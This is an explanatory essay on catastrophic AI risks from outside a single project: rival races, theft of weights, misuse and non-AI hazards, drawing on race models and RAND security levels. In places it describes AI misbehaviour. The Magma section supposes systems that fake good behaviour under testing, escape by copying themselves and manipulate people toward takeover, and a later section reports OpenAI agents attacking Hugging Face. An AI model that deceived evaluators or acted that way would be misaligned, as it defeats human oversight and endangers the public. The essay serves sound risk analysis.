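# Exogenous risk in AI development: threats from outside a project and what they imply for timing and openness

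## What counts as a risk from outside an AI project

Exogenous risk in AI development is the risk of a catastrophe whose cause lies outside a given AI project. The project can influence such a cause but does not control it. A competitor may release a dangerous system first, a foreign intelligence service may steal the project's work, a terrorist group may use AI to build a weapon, or a war may break out for reasons unrelated to AI. Endogenous risk, by contrast, is the risk of a catastrophe that comes from the project's own systems, staff and decisions.

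Research has focused mostly on endogenous risks. Critch and Russell (2023) noted in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale AI risks, that most papers on the subject had dealt with the misalignment of a single advanced system, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. A project could align its own system and still see a catastrophe because somebody else had failed to align theirs or had not tried.

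### Magma's two risks

Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary company called Magma, a name he took from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Magma has good reason to think that within a year it can build transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to remake science and the economy. It has more than six months, but less than two years, before there is much chance of anyone else deploying such a system. Karnofsky assumes that all this happens very soon, in a world otherwise much like the present one. He also assumes that the technical problem is fairly hard. On this assumption, if Magma trains its systems in the most direct way, by rewarding work that looks good to human judges, they will try to overpower humanity, and a system that behaves well under testing may only have learned to wait for a better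 opportunity.

Magma's leaders run a risk whether they proceed or stop. If they deploy their systems to make money or to cure cancer, the systems may turn out to have goals that nobody wanted. Karnofsky thinks that free access to the internet could be enough for such systems to exploit security holes, copy themselves in great numbers and manipulate people into helping. He calls this action risk. Inaction risk is the risk that someone else will deploy a comparable system if Magma's leaders refuse to build anything so dangerous. A company that goes ahead when Magma does not may well be the less careful of the two.

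Magma has some influence over inaction risk. It could use safe systems to find and patch security flaws across the economy, share its safety methods with competitors, or give governments tools for spotting dangerous projects, but it can't decide what a competitor does. A risk is exogenous when a project can influence it but not control it, and inaction risk is the clearest example.

Karnofsky's pair of terms does not match "exogenous" and "endogenous" exactly, though. His pair is narrower, since both terms concern misaligned AI and leave out thieves, criminals and pandemics. It also classifies risks by what Magma chooses to do, whereas the other pair classifies them by where the cause lies. Theft, for example, has an outside cause, but Magma exposes itself to theft by building a system that can be stolen.

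Other writers have since adapted the scenario. In Redwood Research's *planning for extreme ai risks*, Magma is within a few months of the frontier as of early 2025, with no guarantee of a lead, and AI research and development can be readily automated within three years at the latest.

### A borrowed term

No single source established the meaning of "exogenous risk" for AI. The phrase was used earlier in finance, where Jon Danielsson and Shin (2002) defined endogenous risk as the risk from shocks that the financial system itself generates and amplifies, and exogenous risk as the risk from shocks that arrive from outside it. Danielsson's lecture slides *Endogenous Risk* (2024) compare endogenous risk to poker, where a player's bet changes what the others do next, and exogenous risk to roulette, where a bet has no effect on where the ball lands. The World Economic Forum's *We shouldn’t be comparing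 the coronavirus crisis to 2008* (2020) likens exogenous risk to an asteroid, which comes as a surprise and isn't caused by anything people do.

Hardly any threat to an AI project is completely independent of what the project does. Competitors respond to each other's progress, and thieves target a project because it has something worth stealing. Independence is better treated as a matter of degree, with an asteroid strike at one end of the scale.

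Writers on AI have mostly used other terms for related ideas. Besides "inaction risk", these include "state risk", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed below, and the "background extinction rate", a yearly chance of extinction that *a simple model of agi deployment risk* compares with the risk of deploying a superintelligent system. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) does use "exogenous" and "endogenous", but it treats the whole of society as the system. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the broad competence of a human being, can be endogenous in origin, because it amplifies human aims and institutions, and exogenous in impact, because it may abruptly overwhelm the rules meant to govern it. Under this usage, a reckless competitor would be one of society's own failures of coordination, whereas to Magma the same competitor is an outsider.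 Both descriptions are correct, because whether a risk counts as exogenous depends on where the system's boundary is drawn.

### Four kinds of threat and how they act

Threats from outside a single AI project fall into four kinds. Rivals are companies or states that build comparable systems with less care. Adversaries are spies, thieves and saboteurs who target the project itself. Misuse is the use of AI to cause harm, whether the AI comes from the project or from someone else. Non-AI hazards are wars, pandemics and natural disasters that would threaten the world even if nobody had built advanced AI.

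The simplest way an outside threat can undo careful work is by killing so many people that the quality of the project's safety research no longer matters. A rival's misaligned system, an engineered pathogen or a nuclear war could each do this.

Outsiders can also end the project's lead, either by catching up or by sabotaging the project to set it back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence between states, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, that would make such sabotage routine. Under it, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt before it succeeds.

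An adversary may also steal the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, so after a theft the project can no longer enforce its rules about who may use it and for what.

The last way leaves the project physically untouched. Its leaders fear losing, so they rush and skip tests they would otherwise have run, which can make their own system more dangerous. The fear usually comes from a rival, but a war can also cause it, even if the war has nothing to do with AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that a war between great powers, even one unlikely to end humanity by itself, would make coordination between countries and AI companies much harder. It also argues that a breakdown in international relations could intensify technological competition and so raise the risk from AI.

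### Two older ways of dividing the field

Roman Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) separates causes outside the AI system from causes inside it. It sorts the ways a system can become dangerous into eight categories, by cause and by whether the danger enters before or after deployment. The external causes are deliberate acts, mistakes and the environment, and the internal causes are changes the system makes to itself.

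On this scheme, "external" covers nearly everything that people do to a system, including both a bug introduced by the project's own programmer and a hacker's theft of the source code. The environmental cells hold some exotic cases, such as a harmful AI reconstructed from an extraterrestrial signal, or a cosmic ray that flips the one bit on which a system's friendliness depends. The table is useful for tracing how a flaw got into a system, but less useful to a company asking what it can prevent, since it puts the company's engineers and its enemies in the same category. It also has no obvious cell for a rival's decision to hurry. Critch and Russell found that the table is based on the assumption that a system's creators share one intention, while harm may arise from several systems that different people built for different purposes.

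Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, put the developer at the centre. They were concerned with what they call misaligned prepotent AI, meaning AI whose transformative effect on the world people could neither stop nor survive. Their decision tree sorts every way in which such a system could come into use:

1. If no single team was mainly responsible for developing it, the case is one of uncoordinated development.
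2. If there was such a team and it failed to see that the system would be prepotent, the case is unrecognised prepotence.
3. If the team saw that but failed to see that the system would be misaligned, the case is unrecognised misalignment.
4. If the team knew both things and the deployment happened without its permission, the deployment was involuntary.
5. If the team permitted it, the deployment was voluntary, whether out of indifference, malice or confusion.

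Most attacks on a project belong under involuntary deployment. Hackers may get hold of the code, or soldiers may seize it by force. Critch and Krueger also include cases where a system already in use becomes dangerous later. Interactions with the system may change it, or the world around it may weaken. In the second case, the system stays the same, but a conflict destroys resources or people's ability to coordinate. The system fails to adjust, and humanity can no longer survive an impact it could have survived before.

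Uncoordinated development can also have an outside cause. In an example scenario, one group runs a powerful system that lacks a key ability. Another group publishes an algorithm that supplies it, and the first group's system learns of the algorithm and uses it.

The tree has one limitation for Magma, which is that it is organised around the developers of the dangerous system, whoever they are. If Magma or a rival misjudges its own system, the outcome is unrecognised misalignment in either case, and the two cases can be distinguished only by adding whose team it was. Development races are outside the tree, on a list of social conditions that make the five outcomes more likely.

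Later classifications also need a distinction between risks from inside and outside a project. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) divides the sources of catastrophe into malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Organisational risks include both accidents at Magma, which are endogenous, and accidents at a competitor, which are exogenous to Magma. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks described in the literature, records whether each source attributes a risk to a human or an AI. For cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, the sources attribute 76% of the risks to human decisions or actions, but this figure doesn't show whether those people worked for the developer.

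### Four cases on the boundary

The definition of exogenous risk looks clean until someone applies it to particular events.

A foreign intelligence service might bribe one of Magma's engineers to copy the model weights. Yampolskiy lists sabotage by anyone with access, even a janitor, as an external and deliberate cause. Under Critch and Krueger's classification, the theft is an unauthorised release, in which someone other than the developers obtains the system against their wishes, although here one of the developers helped. It seems most sensible to classify the bribe and the engineer's act separately. If staff count as part of the project, the bribe is exogenous and the engineer's act is endogenous. Magma cannot decide whether a spy service makes the attempt, but it does decide whom it hires, how many people can copy the weights, and whether one person can do so alone.

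The thief might also run the stolen model and cause a disaster. Critch and Krueger imagine thieves who deploy a system without knowing that it is misaligned. In that case, the disaster required both Magma, which built the misaligned model but kept it contained, and the thief, who deployed it. If the model was aligned and the thief retrained it for an attack, the event looks more like ordinary misuse, though still of a model Magma made.

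Asking who caused the harm does not get much further here. It helps more to ask how much risk Magma's work added, which is its marginal risk:

marginal risk = chance of catastrophe with the action − chance of catastrophe without it

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of some attack is 3% if Magma trains a model and 2% if it does not. The marginal risk of training the model is then one percentage point. Outsiders affect even this risk, because it depends on what other models a thief could have used instead of Magma's. The theft adds little risk if an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, would have served the thief almost as well, but it may account for nearly all the danger if Magma's model was far ahead of every other. The marginal risk can also be negative, for instance when Magma deploys a safe system that strengthens the world's defences.

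The customer who asks Magma's model for help with a weapon is a different sort of outsider. The harmful intention is his, but Magma trained the model, sold him access and chose the safeguards. Critch and Krueger attribute harmful interactions after deployment to developers who did not establish adequate controls. In Critch and Russell's accountability tree, the classification would depend on what Magma expected. The case is "willful indifference" if Magma expected the harm and went ahead for profit, and "worse than expected" if it expected a large and beneficial effect.

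*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who for most risks assigned primary responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as regulators. Who should deal with a risk is a separate question from where it starts, so a developer such as Magma may owe the public protection against criminals it did not create. It can do far less about criminals who use a competitor's model, and that misuse lies much further outside its project.

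In a last hypothetical case, Magma announces an impressive result and a rival drops its safety tests to catch up. The rival makes that decision, but Magma's announcement prompted it. The finance literature illustrates this kind of feedback with London's Millennium Footbridge, which, as the Systemic Risk Centre recounts, had to close two days after it opened in June 2000. People's ordinary steps moved the deck slightly, and when everyone adjusted their stance at the same time, the deck swayed more. The walkers felt the sway as something happening to them, even though they were all adding to it. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand describe market volatility similarly, as a disturbance that comes from outside and is enlarged by feedback within the market.

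*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models an AI race in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. The race is endogenous to the industry, but the other firms' haste is exogenous to each firm. Unlike an asteroid strike, this haste is partly a response to the firm's own conduct.

We can roughly measure how external a threat is by asking how much the probability of catastrophe would change if the project acted differently and everything else stayed the same. The probability would not change for an asteroid, but it might change a great deal for a customer's misuse of the project's own model. Rivals and thieves fall somewhere in between. War does too, since destabilising AI developments could raise the odds of conflict between great powers, as Hendrycks and colleagues warn.

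Which risks count as external depends on whose point of view is taken. Karnofsky says he centred his discussion on Magma only for convenience and would say largely the same things about other AI labs, so Magma's action risk is part of every other company's inaction risk. Two companies may each be right that the main danger comes from the other, and together cause that danger by hurrying in response to it. For a government with authority over both, the whole race is an internal risk, which it can limit in ways that neither company can.

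### Risks that build up and risks that come at once

Outside threats also differ in how their risk changes over time, which matters when deciding whether to wait. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the basic distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which it could happen. Transition risk, which Bostrom calls step risk, is the one-off risk of a change, such as the deployment of a superintelligent system, and it generally does not depend on how long the change takes. State risk is therefore a reason to leave the vulnerable condition soon, while transition risk gives no general reason to hurry or delay.

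The usual way to put a number on a state risk is the hazard rate, the chance per year that a given catastrophe happens if it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard rate *h*, the chance of catastrophe within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* uses an illustrative background risk of 0.1% a year, which adds up to about 1% over ten years and about 9.5% over a century. The century figure is slightly below 10% because each year's risk applies only if the world has survived until then.

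Many non-AI hazards fit the category of state risk fairly well. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* puts asteroids, nuclear war and climate change in that category, but it counts the arrival of dangerous new technologies such as synthetic biology and nanotechnology as a transition risk. Magma's own deployment of a superintelligent system is also a transition risk.

Rivals fit partly under both headings. When a rival deploys, the world goes through the same kind of transition that Magma was hesitating over. But while Magma waits, a rival could deploy in any year, so the total risk grows with each year of waiting, much as a state risk does. The yearly rate also changes. In Karnofsky's scenario, a rival is unlikely to deploy during Magma's lead and becomes more likely to once the lead runs out. When the rate changes, the chance of getting through the whole period is the product of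 the chances of getting through each year. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1% in the first year, 10% in the second and 30% in the third. The total risk is then 1% after one year, about 11% after two and about 38% after three. The first year of delay adds little risk and the third adds much more, so an average rate over the whole period would mislead Magma's leaders about both. The rate can also jump suddenly, because a thief who passes the weights to a rival can take Magma from the first year's rate to the third's in a single day.

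## Rival projects that are less careful

A less careful rival can endanger Magma by deploying an unsafe system first or by frightening Magma's leaders into skipping tests. Even a careful rival that is far behind can cause the second problem if Magma's leaders think it is close.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recalls that during the Second World War, physicists in both the American and the German nuclear programmes worried that an atomic explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run any such risk. He later settled on a limit of about three in a million, and the work continued because the calculated risk was slightly lower. In Germany, according to the armaments minister Albert Speer, the same worry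 contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue a bomb. If Speer was right, the Americans accepted a small chance of killing everyone to beat a competitor that had decided against building the weapon. Polborn also doubts that the chance was as small as they thought, because the calculation depended on their understanding of the physics. An early hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the predicted force because its designers had misjudged one ingredient of the fuel.

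### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

How far such fear pushes a project depends on the race it is in. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked this out for an imaginary race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Their model has five parts:

1. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely.
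2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions cost it ground in the race. The team with the highest score builds its AI first and wins.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' safety levels have no effect on this.
5. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster 0, and another team's success 1 − *e*. Here *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

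The maximum *μ* sets how much talent and resources matter compared with risk-taking. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so cutting corners rarely changes the result when *μ* is high but can put a mediocre team ahead when *μ* is low.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The easiest case is the one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose every team has chosen the same safety level *s*, and one of them considers lowering it by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning goes up by *ε*/*μ*, and winning, as opposed to watching someone else win, is worth *s* × *e*. On the other side, the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that event it now faces an extra risk *ε* of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

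*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If *μ* is at least *e* × *n*, every team chooses total safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*). Extra teams increase the danger because the gain from skimping on safety stays the same while the expected harm to the team doing it shrinks. A team suffers from its own recklessness only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win when there are more of them.

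When each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, its safety level is *c* / (*en* − *e* + 1), up to the maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take the most risk, though the strongest team still wins.

When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on the gap *Δ* between it and the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*, which would also be its chance of a good outcome. Letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*) to the runner-up, where *e* is the level of enmity. The two options are equally good when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader with a margin of 0.3 is limited to a safety level of 0.3, and its AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

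Working out the formulas for *μ* = 1 gives these chances of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The percentages depend on an invented scale, so only the direction in which they change is informative. Both enmity and extra teams raise the risk in every column. Knowledge raises it too, since the teams that know nothing are the safest in every row. This matters for how much a developer should publish.

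Extra teams do not always add risk. With *μ* = 5, enmity of 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team seldom beats four others. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the same increase in teams raises the chance of disaster from about 10% to 22%, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival.

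Racing teams are themselves worse off when both skimp on precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for a team's expected payoff from the race. For two teams with full enmity, *μ* = 1 and no knowledge, the payoff is 0.25 each. If both took every precaution, each would still win half the time and have an expected payoff of 0.5.

A less careful rival never wins in this model. In the first case all teams are equally careful, and in the other two the strongest team always wins. Rivals add to the risk just by being present, so Armstrong and colleagues mainly describe the danger that comes from fear of rivals.

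They also treat safety as purely a disadvantage. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objected that teams have a reason to make their systems safe in at least some respects, because an unsafe system would not be effective in the real world. This is a fair point about faults that customers notice, but it applies much less to the fault Karnofsky worries about, a system that behaves well under testing because it is waiting for a better opportunity.

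### Firms that race at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, uses a budget instead of the abstract score. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in "doom" but delays its arrival. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, the paper assumes that firms see enormous value in being first and that a catastrophe is possible if someone develops or deploys AGI unsafely.

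Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts money towards speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

They also find a critical market size above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm, yet firms still race. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well join and hope to win.

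An example with invented numbers, much simpler than the economists' model, shows how this can be rational. Suppose that being first is worth 1 to a firm, that doom is worth −10 to every firm, and that AGI has a 15% chance of ending in doom. Building AGI first is then worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 10 = −0.65, so a firm with no competitors would not build it. But if four others are already racing, staying out is worth −1.5, because the firm faces the risk of doom either way. Joining, with a one-in-five chance of winning, is worth about −1.33, so the firm joins. It would still join if its entry raised the chance of doom to 16%, but not if it raised it to 17%. Every firm can reason this way even if they would all prefer that there were no race.

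*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result using methods from investment theory. Under certain conditions, which it calls the "suicide region", competition forces firms to deploy as fast as possible even though they expect a loss.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the chance of doom reverses when the number of firms passes the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each firm can then spend more on safety as well as capabilities. A cap on computing power could therefore make a small industry less safe.

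### Where the models agree and what they leave out

In both models, competition alone can lead careful people to take large risks, even if no one is malicious or stupid. With the exception noted above, adding competitors also increases the danger in both. Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot represent a race that everyone would rather call off, because its worst outcome is worth 0 and building AI is never worse than leaving it unbuilt. The NBER model can represent such a race, and it also covers how soon AGI arrives. The older model is more useful for studying enmity between teams and what they know about each other.

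The agreement about the number of rivals is weaker than it looks, because Polborn had independently reached a different result a year before the NBER paper. In his 2025 model, each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on a risky technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but beyond some unknown point they destroy everyone. Only the loosest player's choice determines whether that happens, so a stricter player can relax to that level and become more competitive without adding danger. All players end up equally loose, and which levels can last depends only on the player who most wants to win.

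In this model, recklessness is worst with two competitors and falls as more join, because a small gain in strength is then less likely to decide who wins. Polborn says this holds only if the prize is fairly small compared with the loss from a catastrophe. His formula implies that three competitors are worse than two once a player would gain more from winning than it would lose in a catastrophe.

The disagreement arises because Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team's carelessness matters only if that team wins, while Polborn assumes that it always matters, since all the players run their technologies at once. Polborn's assumption fits today's market better, because several companies sell advanced models at the same time. But he also assumes that a second reckless system adds no danger beyond the first. If each deployment is a separate chance for something to go wrong, copying a careless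 rival adds risk, and so does each new competitor.

Real companies also watch each other and can change their minds. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe both race models as static because firms decide only once. In their own model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed rate *g*, slower than full speed. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits, and the hazard rate does not fall as the firm moves further above the threshold. If the firms pause, the risk continues until the threshold catches up.

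The firms may "race" at full speed or "pace" themselves along the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at a rate *α* − *β*, where *α* measures how much a firm's own progress helps it and *β* how much its rival's progress hurts it. If both pace, profits grow only *g* times as fast, so racing adds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to their growth rate. The effective hazard is a single rate that sums up the danger of racing from the threshold. If it is at least as large as this extra growth, two firms that are level with each other at the threshold do at least as well by pacing as by racing.

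Suppose racing would make profits grow by 20% a year and safety advances at half of full speed. The extra growth from racing is then 10% a year, so pacing is worthwhile once the effective hazard reaches about 10% a year. The firms race when the hazard is low, and when it is high enough, pacing is the only equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study. At hazard levels in between, the firms may race or pace, and two firms may race only because each expects the other to, although both would earn more by pacing.

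This is more hopeful than the static models, since it shows that selfish firms can restrain each other without a government. But the firms count only their own lost profits, so they would not find it worthwhile to slow down until the yearly chance of disaster reached 10%, which is far more than the public would want to bear.

Rivalry can delay deployment as well as hasten it. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that the advantage of moving first can lead firms to deploy too early, but that firms may also wait in order to learn from a rival's experiments at the rival's expense. A careful company can wait only if coming second would not do it too much harm.

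### How long leads last

In the Armstrong model with public information, the size of the leader's lead determines how much safety it can maintain without falling behind. In practice, leads are short. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped this index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top position has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model held it for about seven weeks.

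These figures count models, though, so the count rises even when a company overtakes its own best model. A company's lead may therefore last longer than seven weeks, but the count alone doesn't show how much longer.

A developer's lead over the general public is longer. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it estimated the lag at around three months. The lag measures how long the number of possible rivals stays small.

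The lag can be longer for particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on hacking and other cyber tasks at six to seven months in October 2026. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months that summer. According to NDTV, the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025.

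The best current estimate is that China trails the United States by about seven months. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own paper, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, puts the lag at three to six months. Neither CAISI nor DeepSeek is neutral, and Epoch AI's average lies between their figures.

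The gap may have narrowed since then. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) put its results at the level of the frontier. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compared models on the 35 tests that Moonshot published. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but beat Claude Fable 5, a stronger Anthropic model, on only 12. Moonshot chose which tests to publish, so these results are weak evidence that the gap has closed. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the gap may even be widening, because American firms now use AI to speed up the development of their next models.

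All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. Companies often have stronger models in-house, and Magma's leaders would know about their own but not their competitors', so they could easily overestimate their lead.

Karnofsky gave Magma a lead of more than six months. An American company today might have that large a lead over Chinese developers, but probably not over other American ones. If a company stays on top for only as long as the median top model does, a two-week delay for extra tests uses up more than a quarter of its lead.

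### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 showed how one developer's failure can affect people who had no part in its work. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers worldwide.

The attack showed that a failure at a leading developer can harm an outsider. However careful Hugging Face was with its own AI work, it had no control over how OpenAI supervised its agents. Any of OpenAI's competitors would have been in the same position. The attack was far from a catastrophe, but with more capable agents the damage could be much worse. It doesn't prove that racing makes developers careless, since a company without competitors could have made the same mistake.

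### Does racing produce racing?

A careful project may have helped to create its own rival. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that two powers developing AI face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing no matter what the other does. One of its objections is that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. A country or company that speeds up to stay ahead may then end up with the same lead as before and less time for safety.

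The yearly risks invented for Magma in the previous section illustrate how large this effect could be. They came to about 11% over two years of waiting. If a hasty announcement by Magma leads its rivals to move a year sooner, the risks for those two years become 10% and 30%, and the total rises to 37%. Magma's leaders might then cite their rivals' speed as a reason to hurry, even though Magma's own haste caused part of it.

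The NBER economists' work supports this objection. They find that if one company can credibly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can be better off.

Defenders of racing can reply that a project causes only part of its rivals' haste. Moonshot and DeepSeek compete with each other and with the whole American industry, so they would be unlikely to stop because one company did. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports this point, because even in its cooperative equilibrium a firm that is behind always races until it catches up. The leader's restraint can keep the two firms from continuing to race once they are level, but it doesn't slow the firm that is behind.

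Restraint also has to be visible, because a company that slows down in private gives its competitors no reason to do the same. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a related model to show that the risk of disaster rises when firms don't learn right away that a rival has stopped.

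How much a project contributes to the rivalry it faces depends on its position. The objection is strongest for a leader whose announcements set the pace for everyone else, particularly if it has only one or two serious competitors and they can check what it is doing. The reply is stronger for a company some months behind in a crowded field, since its rivals would probably continue at about the same speed without it.

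## Theft, espionage and sabotage

A rival that is months behind can catch up, and save most of the expense, by stealing the finished model instead of doing the missing research. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the words and parts of words that a language model processes). Besides the weights, a thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the structure of the network before training), which the weights may reveal.

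Theft also removes the developer's safeguards. A thief has no account for the developer to monitor or close, and can retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Magic, which develops coding models, says in its safety policy that refusal training and monitoring generally work only while the models are securely in its possession. The policy is excerpted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

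Even a thief who means no harm may run a stolen model before anyone has finished checking whether it is aligned, and nobody can recall the copies. Nevo and colleagues count at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

### A theft in month two

Suppose Magma finishes training a model nine months before its nearest rival could deploy one as good. Magma plans six months of safety work before it deploys, which leaves three months to spare. At the end of month two, the rival steals the weights. It needs one more month to set up the computers to run them, so it can deploy at the end of month three. The theft has cut Magma's remaining lead from seven months to one.

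Magma's leaders could finish the safety work, but by then the rival may have been running the model for three months. Or they could deploy at the end of month three to avoid falling behind, but they would have to skip half the safety work. The rival, which is the less careful company, also has a less safe version of the model, because its copy has had only two months of that work.

All this assumes that Magma notices the theft. Nevo and colleagues report that most intrusions by sophisticated attackers go undiscovered for years. Magma's leaders might therefore carry on with the original plan, believing that they have seven months left. They might also wrongly suspect a theft and cut their safety work short.

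The rival benefits more slowly if it steals ideas instead of weights. If it takes Magma's training methods at the end of month two and needs four months to train its own model, it can deploy at the end of month six. Magma can still complete its safety work, but it has lost its three spare months, and any delay will put it behind the rival.

Research methods are harder to protect than model weights. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that some methods can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. They also report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that stole a year's worth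 of improvements could train an equally capable model with roughly a third of the computing power.

Theft is partly a state risk, since thieves have more time to steal a model that is stored for longer. At a hypothetical hazard rate of 5% a month, the chance of a theft during six months of safety work is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. A developer who plans a long period of testing therefore also needs to plan how to guard the model.

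### RAND's five security levels

How much protection is enough depends on who is trying to break in. Nevo and colleagues, writing for the American research organisation RAND, defined five security levels by the most capable attacker that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
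| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
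| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state resources |

SL3 covers insiders as well as criminal syndicates. A disgruntled employee has far less money than a syndicate but already has access, and Nevo and colleagues judged that stopping one takes about as much investment as stopping the other.

The levels cover people as well as computers. Nevo and colleagues asked experts how likely various methods would be to bring an attacker closer to the weights of an average technology company with SL1 protection. For bribery, the experts roughly estimated 60–80% for the most capable criminal groups and over 80% for a state's top-priority operation. A frontier developer should be better protected than an average company, but strong encryption does little to stop an engineer with access who accepts a bribe.

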